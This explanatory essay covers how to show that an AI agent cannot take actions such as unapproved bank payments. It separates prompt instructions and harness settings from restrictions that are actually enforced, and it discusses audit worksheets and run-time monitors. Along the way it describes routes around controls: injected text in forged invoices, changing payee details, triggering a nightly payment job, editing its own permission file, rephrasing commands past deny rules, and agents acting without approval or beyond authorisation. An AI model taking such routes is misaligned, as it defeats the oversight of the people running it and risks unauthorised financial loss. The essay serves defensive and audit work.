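# Proving that an AI agent cannot perform specified actions: settings, enforced restrictions and the evidence for them

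## What it means to say that an agent cannot do something

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop and acts through tools, which are ordinary programs that do things like read a mailbox or change a database entry. Organisations that deploy agents often say that an agent cannot do certain things, such as email anyone outside the company or spend money. Customers, auditors and regulators then have to decide how far to rely on such a claim. If an agent is said to be unable to spend money, the bank may refuse its transfers, or the model may only have been given a written instruction not to make any.

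To say precisely that an agent cannot do something is to make an exclusion claim, which is a claim that a named agent could not bring about a named effect in a named period. The effect is a change in the world, such as money leaving an account, however it happens. Such claims are hard to prove, for a reason computer scientists understood long before there were agents. A secure system has to prevent all unauthorised use, which Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, called "a negative kind of requirement". Anyone who wants to prove that a system meets this requirement must show that they have anticipated every possible threat.

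### The invoice agent

An invented firm uses an agent to handle its incoming invoices. The agent has three tools. One reads invoices from a shared mailbox, another edits supplier records (name, address, bank details) in the accounting system and in the bank's list of payees, and the third drafts payments at the bank. The finance manager looks at each draft in the bank's app on her phone, then releases or deletes it. A director administers the account. He decides who may log in, creates the credentials that programs use and sets the approval rules. The firm keeps all its money in one current account. The model runs on its vendor's servers, and the software around it runs on a machine that the firm rents from a cloud provider.

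The firm claims to a customer's auditor that, from 1 to 30 June 2026, the agent could not cause money to leave the firm's account without a person's approval. The auditor is the verifier, the outsider who has to check this claim.

Banks that open their systems to customers' programs make roughly this distinction. A program sends the bank an access token, a secret string that serves as its credential, and the token's scopes limit what the bank will do for its holder. Revolut, which offers business accounts, lists four scopes. The WRITE scope lets a program update payees and issue payment drafts, but starting a transaction requires the PAY scope. The invented firm's agent has a token with a WRITE-type scope and permission to read.

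According to Revolut's *Payment drafts*, a draft stays a draft until someone sends it for processing in the Revolut app. Another Revolut page with the same title requires a second person's approval only if the payment, or the person making it, falls under an approval process, and the customer decides whether there is one. Mercury, which also offers business accounts, is stricter. Under its *Request to send money*, payments queue for approval in the web interface, and the approver must be someone other than the user who created the token.

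### From the model's text to the bank

Suppose a packaging supplier sends an invoice for 4,200 euros. The harness is the software that runs the model, passes on its tool calls and usually writes the log. It sends the model the conversation so far and a description of each tool, and the model answers with more text. *How tool use works*, Anthropic's guide for developers who build on its Claude models, states, "The model never runs anything on its own." Here the model produces a tool call, a structured request that gives the name of a tool and its arguments. This one requests a draft payment of 4,200 euros to this payee from the current account.

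The harness extracts the arguments and runs the tool's code, which attaches the token and sends a request to the bank. The bank's server checks the token's scope, stores a draft and returns a reference number. The harness adds that number to the conversation and runs the model again, repeating this loop until the model answers without calling a tool. No money moves until the finance manager presses a button in the app and the bank debits the account, perhaps a day later, when the agent is already working on other invoices.

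The action can fail at any point along this path. The harness can drop the call, the tool's code can reject the amount, the bank can refuse the token, or the finance manager can delete the draft. A verifier will care which of these the firm relies on, because the firm can alter the harness, and the agent can too if it has certain tools, but neither can alter the bank's software.

Some calls do not reach the firm's harness in time for it to stop them. Anthropic runs some tools, including web search and code execution, on its own servers, and the operation is normally over before the firm's software receives the response. The model may also be able to reach a credential that nobody intended it to reach. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes an early version of its hosted agent service in which code that Claude had written ran in the same container (an isolated software environment)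 as the credentials. An attacker who slipped instructions into the model's input could obtain them just by getting the model to read its own environment. Anthropic then moved the tokens out of reach of that code. If the invoice agent's machine also held a PAY token for an unrelated program, the narrow scope of the agent's own token would do little to prevent payments.

### Five things "cannot" may mean

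When the firm writes that its agent cannot pay without approval, it may have any of these in mind:

- The agent did not do it: no unapproved payment left the account in June.
- Someone told the agent not to do it, in the instructions that the model reads at the start of each run.
- The option is off: a line in the harness's configuration disables payments or demands a confirmation.
- The agent lacks the skill: it would not manage to find its way through the bank's interface and make a payment.
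- The agent lacks the means: nothing that it can send, to any program within its reach, ends in an unapproved payment.

An exclusion claim is about means. The other four statements can all be true while the claim is false.

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) points out that a configuration can show what an agent could do, but only the record of a run shows what it did. A single unapproved payment caused by the agent in June disproves the firm's claim that the agent could not pay without approval. Thirty days without such a payment do not prove the claim, since the agent may never have tried to make one.

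Instructions and options are both settings because they work only if the agent or its harness follows them, and anyone who controls either can change them. An approval can be a setting too. Zhao describes a hypothetical firm that promises that a person approves every external email. One email goes out after the agent's chat interface logs a confirmation, but the server that issues permissions holds no grant for it. If the server's log is complete, Zhao counts the firm's claim, restated as a checkable policy, as contradicted. The invoice firm would have the same problem if its finance manager clicked "approve" in the agent's chat window but the bank would have paid without the click.

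Lack of skill is a fact about one model at one date. Testers can gather statistical evidence for it, but it tends not to last. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 ended tasks too early as it neared the limit of the text it could hold, and built a correction into its harness. Claude Opus 4.5 didn't behave this way, so the correction was no longer needed. That weakness was harmless, but in the same post Anthropic applies the reasoning to security, arguing that giving an agent a token with narrow rights still assumes something about what the model cannot work out how to do with it. A firm that relies on its agent's lack of skill to rule out an action would have to prove that lack again every time it changed the model.

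Whether an agent has the means to make a payment depends on the token, the bank and the approval rule, not on the model's character. The claim that it cannot pay can therefore be true even if the model is clever and is following orders that a forger hid in an invoice. People can inspect the token, the bank and the approval rule because these have owners and written rules, but nobody can yet read a model's weights and conclude that it will never attempt a payment.

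### A check that nothing gets around

The standard account of what such a restriction needs comes from *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972). The US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, and it had to assume that one of them was malicious, held a legitimate account and could run his own programs. The study set out the idea of a reference monitor for this case. Whenever a program tries to use data, a device or another program, the monitor checks the attempt against a list of what that program's user may do. This list can take the form of a table with a row for each user or program and a column for each thing they might use. In the invoice agent's row, the cells for the mailbox, the supplier records and the drafts have entries, while the cell for releasing payments is empty.

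A table cannot enforce itself, so Anderson set three requirements for the mechanism that applies it. The mechanism must be tamper-proof. It must always be invoked, because any programs exempt from the check become part of the security apparatus and have to meet the same standard. And it must be small enough to analyse and test completely, because otherwise nobody can know that it works in all cases. Certification in his scheme also requires a proof that no program can circumvent the mechanism.

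His example of failure is the HIS 635, a computer of the time with a hardware register that confined each user's program to its own area of memory. To read or write a file, however, the program had to call the operating system, most of which ran with that confinement suspended, so the check was not always invoked. Even if the operating system itself counted as the check, it had between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to examine completely.

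Many agent designs check tool calls as the harness passes them to tools. *Kairos* (2026), which proposes a security monitor for agents, argues that a monitor placed there covers only the actions an agent declares. An agent that can run code may write a script that contacts the bank directly, without ever making a tool call named "pay". *Kairos* therefore puts its monitor at the boundary of the host machine, through which every input and output has to pass. This meets the requirement that the monitor is always invoked, provided that the isolation around the agent leaves no other channel. The design assumes that the monitor is also small and tamper-proof.

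For the invoice agent, the best candidate for a reference monitor is the bank's own check on tokens and approvals. Every payment from the account goes through the bank, and the agent cannot rewrite the bank's software. The third requirement, that the monitor be small enough to verify, is hard to meet because the bank's systems are large and neither the firm nor the auditor will ever read them. The argument therefore has to rest on trust in the bank, which is probably reasonable, but the firm should record that it is relying on that trust.

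### What the claim rests on

The trusted base is the hardware, software and people whose failure would make the exclusion claim false. "Trusted" here means that the claim depends on them, whether or not they are trustworthy.

Even a very careful design leaves a fair amount in the trusted base. *Agenra* (2026) describes a reference monitor for tool calls whose core carries machine-checked proofs. Its guarantees still depend on the compiler and the runtime, and on nobody being able to modify the monitor or the path by which calls reach it. They also depend on the application correctly describing what each tool does and how approvals are granted. A compromised directory can return the wrong address even when the monitor applies its rule correctly. The monitor also cannot enforce a requirement that the policy's writers left out.

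For the firm's claim about June, the trusted base would include the bank's payment system, the director who sets the approval rules, and every machine that holds a PAY token. It would include the finance manager only because she has to keep her banking password where the agent cannot use it. Otherwise, a release in the app would no longer show that a person had made it. Her judgement does not matter to the claim as worded, since a careless approval is still an approval. The model is not part of the trusted base as long as the bank enforces the restriction, but if the firm has only an instruction in the prompt, the model is all or most of it.

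### Permission and authority

An empty cell in the table means that an agent lacks a permission, but the agent may still be able to cause the same effect indirectly. In *Paradigm Regained*, Miller and Shapiro distinguish permission, which is what a program may do to the things it can access directly, from authority, which covers all the effects it can cause, including through other programs that act on its requests. In their example, Alice may read a certain file and Bob may not. If Alice sends Bob copies of the text, Bob has authority to read the file, although no permissions have changed.

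Now suppose that the firm's accounting system runs a nightly job with its own PAY token, and that the job settles any invoice whose supplier record is marked "pay automatically". The agent may edit supplier records. If it sets the mark, the job pays the invoice as designed, without anyone's approval. The agent never had permission to pay, and an auditor who looked only at its token would have found nothing wrong. More subtly, the agent could misdirect a payment without the nightly job by replacing a supplier's bank details with those on a forged invoice. The finance manager then releases a draft payment to a supplier whose name she knows. Whether her approval satisfies the claim depends on how the claim is worded.

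One can start to bound an agent's authority by looking only at permissions. If no chain of permitted requests leads from the agent to a payment, one can rely on the conclusion that the agent cannot cause one. If there is a chain, it might be able to. Miller and Shapiro get a tighter bound by also considering how the programs along the chain behave. For the nightly job, that means someone has to read its code.

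The chain of steps can also include changes to the rules themselves. Saltzer and Schroeder ask, "Is there any way that O'Hara could access file X?" To answer, they check whether O'Hara has access, then whether he can change who has access, then whether he can change who may change it, and so on. For the invoice agent, this means asking whether it can create a token, switch off the approval rule or add an administrator. Stripe, a payment processor, lets customers close part of this route. According to its *Set up two-party approvals*, they can require a second person's approval for changes to the approval rules as well as for refunds. For certain other actions, however, Stripe offers this requirement only when the request uses an API key (another kind of credential) that the customer has tagged as belonging to an agent. An agent with access to an untagged key could therefore avoid the approval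 requirement for those actions.

The firm's sentence about June thus raises two questions. Was the restriction enforced, meaning that a component the agent could neither alter nor avoid applied it on every route to the money? And can an outsider check that it was enforced for all of June, without taking the firm's word?

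## Stating the exclusion so that it can be checked

An auditor cannot test the sentence "our agent cannot make payments". It names no account and no month, and the invoice firm's agent does have a part in payments, since it drafts them. Zhao gives a definition that shows what is missing. A claim about an agent is auditable when its author has specified four things:

- the policy that the actions must meet, and its version
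- the actions and the period that the claim covers
- the records that would settle the claim, which the auditor must be able to obtain and whose writers the claim must name
- the decision rule, which fixes the verdict that each possible finding leads to

All four have to be in place before anyone reads a record. Otherwise the firm could wait until an unapproved payment turned up and then say that it had never meant to exclude payments of that sort. The writers of the records have to be named because a record's value depends on who wrote it and who could have changed it. Zhao adapted these conditions from assurance engagements, in which a practitioner checks that the criteria are suitable and the evidence obtainable before accepting the work.

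Rewriting a claim in this form tends to narrow it. The email promise of Zhao's hypothetical firm becomes a claim that every email with an attachment that the agent sent to an external address in March 2026 met version 3 of a policy requiring prior approval. The claim no longer covers emails without attachments, and one approval may cover a batch of documents for the same recipient. A customer who had read only the original promise would probably have assumed that it covered more.

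The decision rule allows three verdicts. The claim is contradicted if the records establish that at least one authenticated action within its scope broke the policy. If the breach is the absence of something, such as an approval, the log that should contain it must be complete for the period, because otherwise the approval may have been given and its entry lost. The claim is supported if there is evidence that the records captured every action in scope, and all of those actions conform to the policy. In all other cases the claim is undecidable, and the auditor names the missing record, which tells the firm which log to keep in later periods.

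### "Could not" and "did not"

Zhao's verdicts apply to claims about what an agent did. The invoice firm claims something stronger. Take all the runs that its agent could have produced in June, given the tokens, approval rules and programs in place at the time. The set includes runs with any invoice in the mailbox and any text from the model. Call a run bad if the agent causes money to leave the account in it without a person's approval. Then:

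- "The agent can do it" means that at least one possible run is bad.
- "The agent cannot do it" means that no possible run is bad.
- "The agent did not do it" means that the run that actually took place was not bad.

*A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution* (Tripathi, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) states that "capability is existential", meaning that one example is enough to prove it. A tester who gets the agent to pay out one cent without approval has proved that it can make unapproved payments. The paper contrasts capability with reliability, which requires every event in the selected run to satisfy the rules. Because reliability covers only that run, even a perfect result shows that the agent did not break the rules during it, but not that the agent cannot break them.

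The run that took place is one of the possible runs, so "could not" implies "did not". The reverse does not follow, because the possible runs include some in which a supplier sends a cleverly forged invoice, and perhaps nobody sent one in June.

*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) shows that a model can complete a test without any unwanted actions even when nothing prevents them. It tested three models on 115 tasks, with and without an added instruction to stop and ask before writing to anything external or to a target that the user had not named. With the instruction, GPT-5.4's rate of unwanted external side effects fell from 12.2 per cent to zero. Only the prompt had changed, so nothing would have blocked such a write if the model had attempted one. With the same instruction, the rates were still 3.5 per cent for Kimi K2.5 and 1.7 per cent for Qwen 3.5 Plus.

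A claim that the agent "could not" do something is also easier to contradict than a claim that it "did not". Suppose that from 10 to 12 June the agent could read a file containing a PAY token, but never opened it. The bank statement shows only approved payments, so the agent did not pay without approval, but for three days it could have. The auditor therefore needs to know whether the restriction held throughout June, and checking the settings on the day of the visit is not enough.

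The firm needs the record of what the agent did, because a configuration cannot show that. It also needs evidence about the mechanism, including which requests the bank would have refused and which routes to the money existed, because the record alone cannot show what the agent could have done.

### Naming the effect

"Payments" in the firm's sentence could mean money leaving the account or calls to a tool named "pay". The agent has no such tool, so the claim is trivially true on the second reading. It is also of little use, because it would stay true even if the agent could start the nightly payment job.

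Coding agents have the same difficulty with files. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can open a file with its built-in Read tool or with a shell command. According to Anthropic, its permission rules name a tool and, optionally, what the tool may be used on. Shell commands can also run inside a sandbox, a confined environment, but Anthropic says the built-in file tools run outside it. The University of Vermont warns its users that both methods reach the same files and that a control on one does not automatically cover the other. An administrator who blocks a folder only in the sandbox settings has therefore not shown that the agent cannot read it.

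If one path is blocked, an agent may well find another. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) reports a model that found alternative unsafe paths once the direct ones were blocked.

Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) describes the problem for programs in general. A rule against sending messages works only if its definition of "send" covers every way the program can send one, including ways "buried deep within the bowels of the target", so somebody has to find them all.

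One way to organise the search is to classify tools by their effects. *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* (2026) assigns effect classes to each tool, and its authorisation policy tests these classes instead of relying on the tool's name. This helps only if the classes are right. If somebody classifies the tool for supplier records only as "edits records", the policy won't cover the payments that the tool can trigger.

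The effect also needs a test that does not depend on the restriction being judged. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026) sets the objective that no executed call with side effects may differ from what the user's request authorises. A separate program puts each call's arguments into a standard form and checks whether the call violated this objective. It never consults the defence, so a call that the defence wrongly let through still counts as a failure. For the invoice firm, this means identifying unapproved payments from the bank's statement rather than from the harness's list of blocked calls.

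### What a run-time check can enforce

Some exclusions are beyond any run-time check, however well someone builds it. Schneider studied mechanisms that watch a program's steps and stop the program when its next step would break the policy. Reference monitors and firewalls are of this kind. Such a mechanism sees one run up to the present moment. It cannot see what the program will do later or what it would have done with different input. Schneider derived three conditions that a policy must meet if a mechanism of this kind is to enforce it:

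1. Whether a run complies depends on that run alone.
2. Once a run has broken the policy, nothing that happens later can repair it.
3. Every run that breaks the policy does so after a finite number of steps.

Policies that meet these conditions are called safety properties, a technical term for rules of the form "this bad thing never happens". A violation can be identified at a definite point in the run, so the mechanism can stop it there.

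"No payment above 1,000 euros" is a safety property. The bank compares the requested amount with the limit and refuses the payment if the amount is higher. The rule may be weaker than its author intended, since the agent could settle the packaging supplier's invoice for 4,200 euros in five payments of 840. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, considers a cap on the total transferred to each recipient in a day. Checking this cap requires a running total for each recipient and a trusted clock, but the check can still be exact.

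Approval before payment is also a safety property. *VIGIL* (2026), a system that enforces rules on agents at run time, treats it as a general pattern in which an action is permitted only after a specific guard. Schneider writes such rules as automata, which are sets of states with permitted steps between them. For the invoice firm, each draft would start as "unapproved". A person's release would move it to "approved", and any later change to the amount or account number would move it back. The automaton would have a payment step only from "approved", so the check would refuse payment from any other state.

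The order of payment and confirmation matters. Ray shows that a check made before each action cannot enforce "every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation", because the confirmation would come after the check. If the check allows the payment, the confirmation may never come, and if it refuses, it may block a payment that somebody would have confirmed. A firm whose finance manager reviews payments the next morning therefore cannot claim that the bank enforced her approval.

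A rule must be a safety property to be enforceable, but not every safety property is enforceable. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2012) distinguishes actions that a mechanism can prevent from those it can only observe, such as the ticking of a clock. In one of its examples, nobody may log in for three time units after a failure. A mechanism can enforce this by observing the failure and the clock and refusing logins during that period. It cannot enforce a rule that every request must lead to a delivery within three time units, because it cannot make the delivery or stop the clock. Similarly, a bank could enforce "no payment within a day of a change to the payee's account number", but a mechanism that can only refuse requests could not ensure that the firm pays every invoice within 30 days.

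"Nothing confidential is revealed" is a much harder promise, partly because it depends on meaning. In Ray's example of an email assistant, the rule against sending personal data to unapproved recipients needs a judge to decide whether a text contains such data. That judge, typically another model, makes mistakes, and for a given judge, reducing misses usually means blocking more harmless messages. Zhao also lists rules such as "discloses no identifying information" among those that cannot be checked from the records.

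The promise may also depend on information flow, meaning what an outsider can infer from the agent's behaviour. *Local Allow, Global Deny* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes a scheduling assistant that may reveal when its user is free, but not why the user is busy. Suppose the same slots are free in two runs, but one busy block is an ordinary meeting in the first and a confidential interview in the second. If the assistant offers Tuesday in the first run and Thursday in the second, its choice has leaked something about the interview. Each offer is harmless on its own, and the violation appears only when someone compares the runs.

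Pandey and colleagues prove that a monitor that examines one run at a time and never raises a false alarm detects no violation of this type. Each run complies on its own, so any flag would be a false alarm. They also tested nine language models as judges. The models approved almost all the actions in such a pair when they saw one action at a time, but flagged the pair when they saw both runs together.

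Schneider's answer is to enforce a stricter rule that implies the desired one. His example forbids a program to send any message after it has read a file. This rule is a safety property, but it also blocks messages that have nothing to do with the file. If a firm can accept losing those messages and has identified every channel, it can claim that "the agent had no means of sending anything outside the firm", which somebody can check, unlike the claim that "the agent revealed nothing confidential".

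### The worksheet for the invoice claim

Zhao uses a worksheet to specify a claim before the audit. The invoice firm must first define "the agent", because the firm might change the model in mid-June and the agent might write a script that does its work. The firm defines the agent as any program that runs on its rented machine or uses its token.

The claim must also specify the effect it excludes. A bank statement shows that money left the account, but not always why, so the firm again adopts a stricter rule and requires a person's approval for every debit, whoever requested it. The only exceptions are the bank's own fees and a direct debit for the office rent, which the agent cannot alter. If the accounting system runs the nightly payment job, the firm must switch that job off before 1 June or drop the claim.

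A drawback of the stricter rule is that a colleague can break it by making an unapproved payment from her own laptop, which does not prove that the agent could have done the same. The decision rule has to account for that case.

"Approval" here means that a person, logged in to the bank's app, releases a draft that shows the amount and the destination account number. If the agent misdirects a payment by changing a supplier's bank details, the payment therefore still counts as approved once the finance manager releases it. This may surprise the customer, so the worksheet should mention it. To exclude such payments, the firm would also have to claim that the agent could not change bank details without a person's approval.

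The dates are ambiguous too. The agent might arrange a payment on 29 June for 3 July. The firm decides to include any debit that results from a request the bank received in June, even if the money leaves later.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim as stated | "Our agent cannot make payments." |
| Claim to check | From 1 to 30 June 2026, the agent could not cause money to leave the firm's current account without a person's approval. |
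| Policy and version | Payment policy, version 1: the bank debits the account only after a person has released that amount to that account number in the bank's app. Exceptions: bank fees and the direct debit for rent. |
| Agent | Any program that runs on the rented machine or uses the invoice agent's token |
| Actions and period | All debits in June, and later debits that follow from requests received in June. For the mechanism: every route from the agent to a debit that existed at any time in June. |
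| Records and writers | The bank: account statement, log of releases, and history of tokens, scopes, approval rules and administrators. The firm: list of programs and credentials that the agent could reach, with dated changes. |
| Contradicted if | A debit traceable to the agent has no release in a complete log, or the records establish that at some moment in June the agent had a route to an unapproved debit. |
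| Supported if | Every debit in scope has a release or falls under an exception, and the evidence rules out every route to an unapproved debit for the whole of June. |
| Undecidable if | Neither condition holds, for example because nobody can tell who requested an unapproved debit. The auditor names the missing record. |
| Trusted base | The bank's payment system and records, the director, the finance manager's care with her password, and whoever compiles the firm's list |
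| Out of reach | Whether the finance manager understood what she released |
| Result | Blank until the auditor has read the records |

The firm should send this worksheet to the bank in May and ask whether it can supply the records. If the bank shows only the current tokens and approval rules, nobody may be able to establish in July what they were on 12 June. The claim could then be neither confirmed nor refuted, even if every debit had a matching release.

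A completed worksheet defines what would count as proof and shows which entries are weak, but it proves nothing about the agent. The weakest entry here is the list of programs and credentials, which the firm compiles itself. If someone forgets to list a PAY token, the bank's records may not show that the agent could have read it.

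## Telling settings from enforced restrictions

The invoice firm will probably show the auditor several restrictions at once: a line in the prompt, a permission list, a sandbox, a token without the right to pay and an approval rule at the bank. On paper they look alike, because each comes down to a sentence about what the agent may not do. To find out which of them are enforced, the auditor can ask four questions about each one:

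1. Who can change it? The answer has to cover the agent, including any indirect means it has. If the bank sends the director's password-reset links to the shared mailbox, the agent may be able to change whatever the director can change.
2. Which component decides? At the moment of the action, something allows or refuses it. That may be the model, the harness, a second model, the operating system or the bank.
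3. Does any route to the effect avoid that component?
4. Does a change leave a record outside the operator's reach? The operator is whoever runs the agent, here the firm.

A restriction is enforced if the agent cannot change it, a component outside the agent and its harness decides whether to allow the action, and the agent cannot produce the same effect without going through that component. A restriction can work without a record of it, but unless there is a record that the firm cannot edit, the auditor has only the firm's word that the restriction was in place every day in June.

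The agent's three tools can do so little that some of these restrictions would block little. Suppose that the firm adds a command tool, which lets the agent run programs on the rented machine, because some suppliers send their invoices as zip files.

### Instructions that the model reads

The system prompt is the text that the harness puts before the conversation in every run. The firm's prompt contains the sentence "Never make a payment that a person has not approved." The firm's developers can edit the prompt without leaving any trace outside the firm. Nothing in the prompt forces the model to follow this instruction, so if the model requests an unapproved payment, the payment goes ahead unless something else stops it. A forger could also get around the instruction without editing the prompt by hiding text in an invoice, because the model receives the invoice and the prompt as part of the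 same input.

An agent can also overstep its instructions when nobody is attacking it. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) describes an invoice agent that tries to renew a document-signing subscription before it lapses, so that invoice processing can continue. The vendor and the amount may be within the rules, but nobody authorised the agent to sign a contract. The guide calls instructions alone "a weak defense" and recommends enforcing authorisation at the system the action affects. Help Net Security's *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control* reports that specialists who write "The model is never the control" give similar advice; they work in security at Amazon's cloud business and the SANS Institute.

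Many organisations keep longer instructions in a file that the harness loads at the start of each session. For coding agents this file is often called AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md. To measure how often agents follow such a file, Tsuchida, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Follow AGENTS.md?*, took 86 programming tasks from projects that already had one and added a single rule as its last line. The rule required a short marker comment in every Python function that the agent added or changed, so a program could check compliance. They worded the rule in four ways and tried each wording on four combinations of harness and model, running every task three times. A session counted as compliant only if every function in question carried the comment. The compliance rates, in per cent, were:

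| Harness and model | Direct order | Order with a reason | Condition ("If you add...") | Prohibition ("Never add...") |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 5 | 78.0 | 77.2 | 64.2 | 70.7 |
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 5 | 71.6 | 49.4 | 35.6 | 17.3 |
| qwen-code, gpt-oss-120b | 6.7 | 20.4 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| qwen-code, Qwen3-Coder-Next | 1.3 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.0 |

The firm cannot use these rates to estimate how often its agent would make an unapproved payment, because the rule concerned a harmless comment, each style had only one wording, and the tasks came from just ten projects. A model may well follow an instruction about money more reliably. But the same sentence had very different effects on different models, and giving a reason improved compliance in one model and reduced it in another. If the firm changes its model in mid-June, the effect of the restriction changes too, even though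 its wording stays the same.

Tsuchida and colleagues also cite an earlier benchmark of coding agents in which compliance with individual policies ranged from about 80 to 86 per cent. Another study they cite, on rules for AI contributions to open-source projects, is closer to the firm's case because some of the rules called for rejecting a contribution. None of the four models ever complied with those rejection rules, and quoting the exact rule in the prompt did not help.

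The firm may need to make the instructions in its file more specific before it can enforce them. *ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined the instruction files of 64 popular software projects and found 1,361 statements that required, forbade or set conditions on an action. About 83 per cent of these concerned something that a computer can observe, such as a command or the contents of a file, but only about a quarter of that group were specific enough to enforce as written. For example, a program cannot enforce "Run the full test suite before committing" until someone has specified which command runs the tests. The firm's sentence about payments lacked similar detail, which the worksheet supplied by defining "payment" and "approval".

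### Declarations that nothing enforces

Some documents look like restrictions, but no component enforces them. An agent skill, for example, is a folder of instructions, often with scripts, that an agent loads for a particular kind of task. The header of its main file can list pre-approved tools, which an auditor might mistake for the only tools the skill can use. In at least one major agent, the listed tools run without a confirmation prompt, and all the others remain available.

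*Beyond Maliciousness* (Pandey, Singh and colleagues, 2026) compared these lists with the contents of the folders. The researchers collected 6,309 skills from two marketplaces and had a language model read each folder for evidence of what it could do, such as run shell commands or contact a server. Of the 6,061 skills with a readable header, 770 listed any tools. Of these, 59 per cent left out something the folder could do, 39 per cent listed something it did not appear to need, and some did both. Only listing too much changes what happens, because it removes confirmation prompts. The format also has no way to declare that a skill reads credentials, which is probably what the invoice firm would most want to know.

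A model judged the capabilities reported in this study. Three of the five authors work for the company that owns the scanner, which no third party has evaluated. The conclusion that the list restricts nothing does not depend on the scanner, because it follows from the format's specification and the vendor's documentation.

*Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) reports that a user's single approval of a skill at installation lasts across sessions and still applies after the skill's content changes. A skill that the firm approved in May could therefore contain different scripts in June.

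Agents that delegate work to one another publish similar declarations, called agent cards. Red Hat's *Auditing behavioral compliance* (2026) points out that these cards are for discovery and routing, and that nothing in the chain of delegation detects an agent that declares one capability and uses another. If the firm offers such a declaration as evidence, the auditor can stop after asking which component decides whether an action is allowed, because no component makes that decision.

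### Permission lists in the harness

A permission list moves the decision from the model to the harness. In Claude Code, according to Anthropic, each rule denies an action, requires the user's approval for it or allows it. The harness checks the deny rules first, then those that require approval, then those that allow, and acts on the first match. A deny rule for a whole tool removes that tool from what the model receives. The harness compares a narrower rule with the text of each command as the model wrote it, so the same operation written differently can get past the rule. For example, a rule against commands that begin with "git push" does not match a command with an option between the two words. Anthropic warns that such a rule "isn't a security boundary around the program". *ParseGap* (Li, 2026) found that the command checkers of all eight production coding agents it studied allowed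 policy violations, and that 14 of 16 combinations of agent and model produced violations in live trials under configured restriction rules.

Permission lists also tend to grow during use. When Claude Code asks for approval, one option is "Yes, and don't ask again", which for many commands saves a permanent rule to a file in the project. The rule applies to later sessions in the same project, so a developer at the invoice firm who picks this option on 9 June changes the restriction for the rest of the month. The only trace may be a line in a file that the firm controls.

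A setting's label is not good evidence of what it does. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) tested five commercial agents from Anthropic and OpenAI in May and June 2026. Anthropic's Claude chatbot offered three options for each permission: "Always allow", "Blocked" and "Needs approval". With "Needs approval" selected, it sometimes went ahead without asking. In one case it created an email draft, and the browser's technical log showed that the software had marked the tool call as not requiring approval. Asked why, the chatbot said it had inferred permission from the researchers' prompt. They concluded that a model was reviewing some calls in the user's place, and they found no way to turn this off short of blocking the tool.

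ChatGPT's agent mode, which controls a browser on a remote machine, offered no way to set permissions for that browser. The agent used it to open a Gmail account that it would have needed permission to open locally. OpenAI's Codex was more transparent, with a visible switch for automatic review that was off by default. Both products are closed and change quickly, so these observations, made from the outside, may no longer hold for current versions. A screenshot of "Needs approval" does not prove to an auditor that a person approved anything.

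The research proposals were stricter. Twelve of the 21 enforced their policies deterministically, either with ordinary code or by asking the user each time. Eleven used a formal notation for their policies. But Michael and Roesner found none whose enforcement code had been proved correct, and six did not specify what kind of attacker they were meant to defend against.

### An agent that can edit its own settings

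Suppose the firm's permission list denies every command that contacts the bank, and the harness reads this list from a file in the agent's working folder, where the command tool can write. The agent could delete the deny rule, then contact the bank once the harness loads the edited file, perhaps at the start of the next session. This could happen even if the harness applied the list correctly at every step.

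The list blocks the command only if the agent leaves the settings file unchanged, which depends on the model. The list is therefore no stronger than an instruction in the prompt, even though a program applies it. Adding an instruction not to edit the settings file would not help, because following it would also depend on the model.

NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* makes it mandatory to block the agent from writing to any configuration file. Approval from a user in the application should not override the block, and only a person editing the file directly should be able to change it. The guidance also notes that configuration files can define commands that the harness runs at certain moments, often outside the sandbox, so an agent that can write to them may be able to do more than remove its own prohibitions.

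Where a settings file is kept affects whether the agent can undo its rules. Claude Code gives the highest priority to managed settings, which an organisation imposes on its users. It merges permission rules from all sources, and an allow rule cannot make an exception to a deny rule. A deny rule in the managed settings therefore still applies whatever the agent writes in a project file. One mode skips all permission prompts, including those for writes to the folder that holds the project's settings, but an organisation can disable that mode in its managed settings.

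### A second model as guard

A guardrail classifier is a second model that reviews the agent's calls and blocks those it classifies as unsafe. The agent usually cannot edit the classifier, but the harness still has to send it the calls and enforce its decisions. Whoever controls the harness can therefore switch the classifier off, and an outsider needs separate evidence that it ran.

The classifier's verdict is also unreliable because it depends on text, some of which may come from the agent or a forger. Michael and Roesner note that guardrails of this kind are vulnerable to attacks adapted to them. Errors also occur in the other direction, as when ChatGPT refused to send a harmless email that the two researchers had worded like a typical attack. A classifier may well reduce the number of unapproved payments that the invoice agent attempts, but this does not prove that the agent could not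 make one.

### Sandboxes, and isolation that nobody had checked

An operating-system sandbox confines a program and everything the program starts. The kernel, the core of the operating system, checks each attempt to open a file or a network connection. This check also covers scripts the agent writes itself. *Kairos* argued that a check on tool calls can miss such scripts, and NVIDIA recommends controls at the operating-system level for the same reason.

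The invoice firm could use a sandbox to hide the folder where other programs keep their credentials. This restriction is enforced if the agent cannot change the sandbox's rules. It supports the firm's claim by keeping a PAY token out of the agent's reach. But the agent has to connect to the bank's server to create drafts, and a rule about connections treats drafts and payments the same way, so something other than the sandbox must prevent payments.

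A rule in the kernel also covers only what its author wrote into it. Zheng and colleagues built a system that enforces rules on an agent from the kernel. They acknowledge that a rule against running "git" would miss another program that does the same work, although that program's network connections would still be visible. They tested rules that a model had written beforehand on 361 personal-assistant tasks. The agent could not alter the rules, but they prevented only 74 per cent of the unsafe behaviours that occurred without them.

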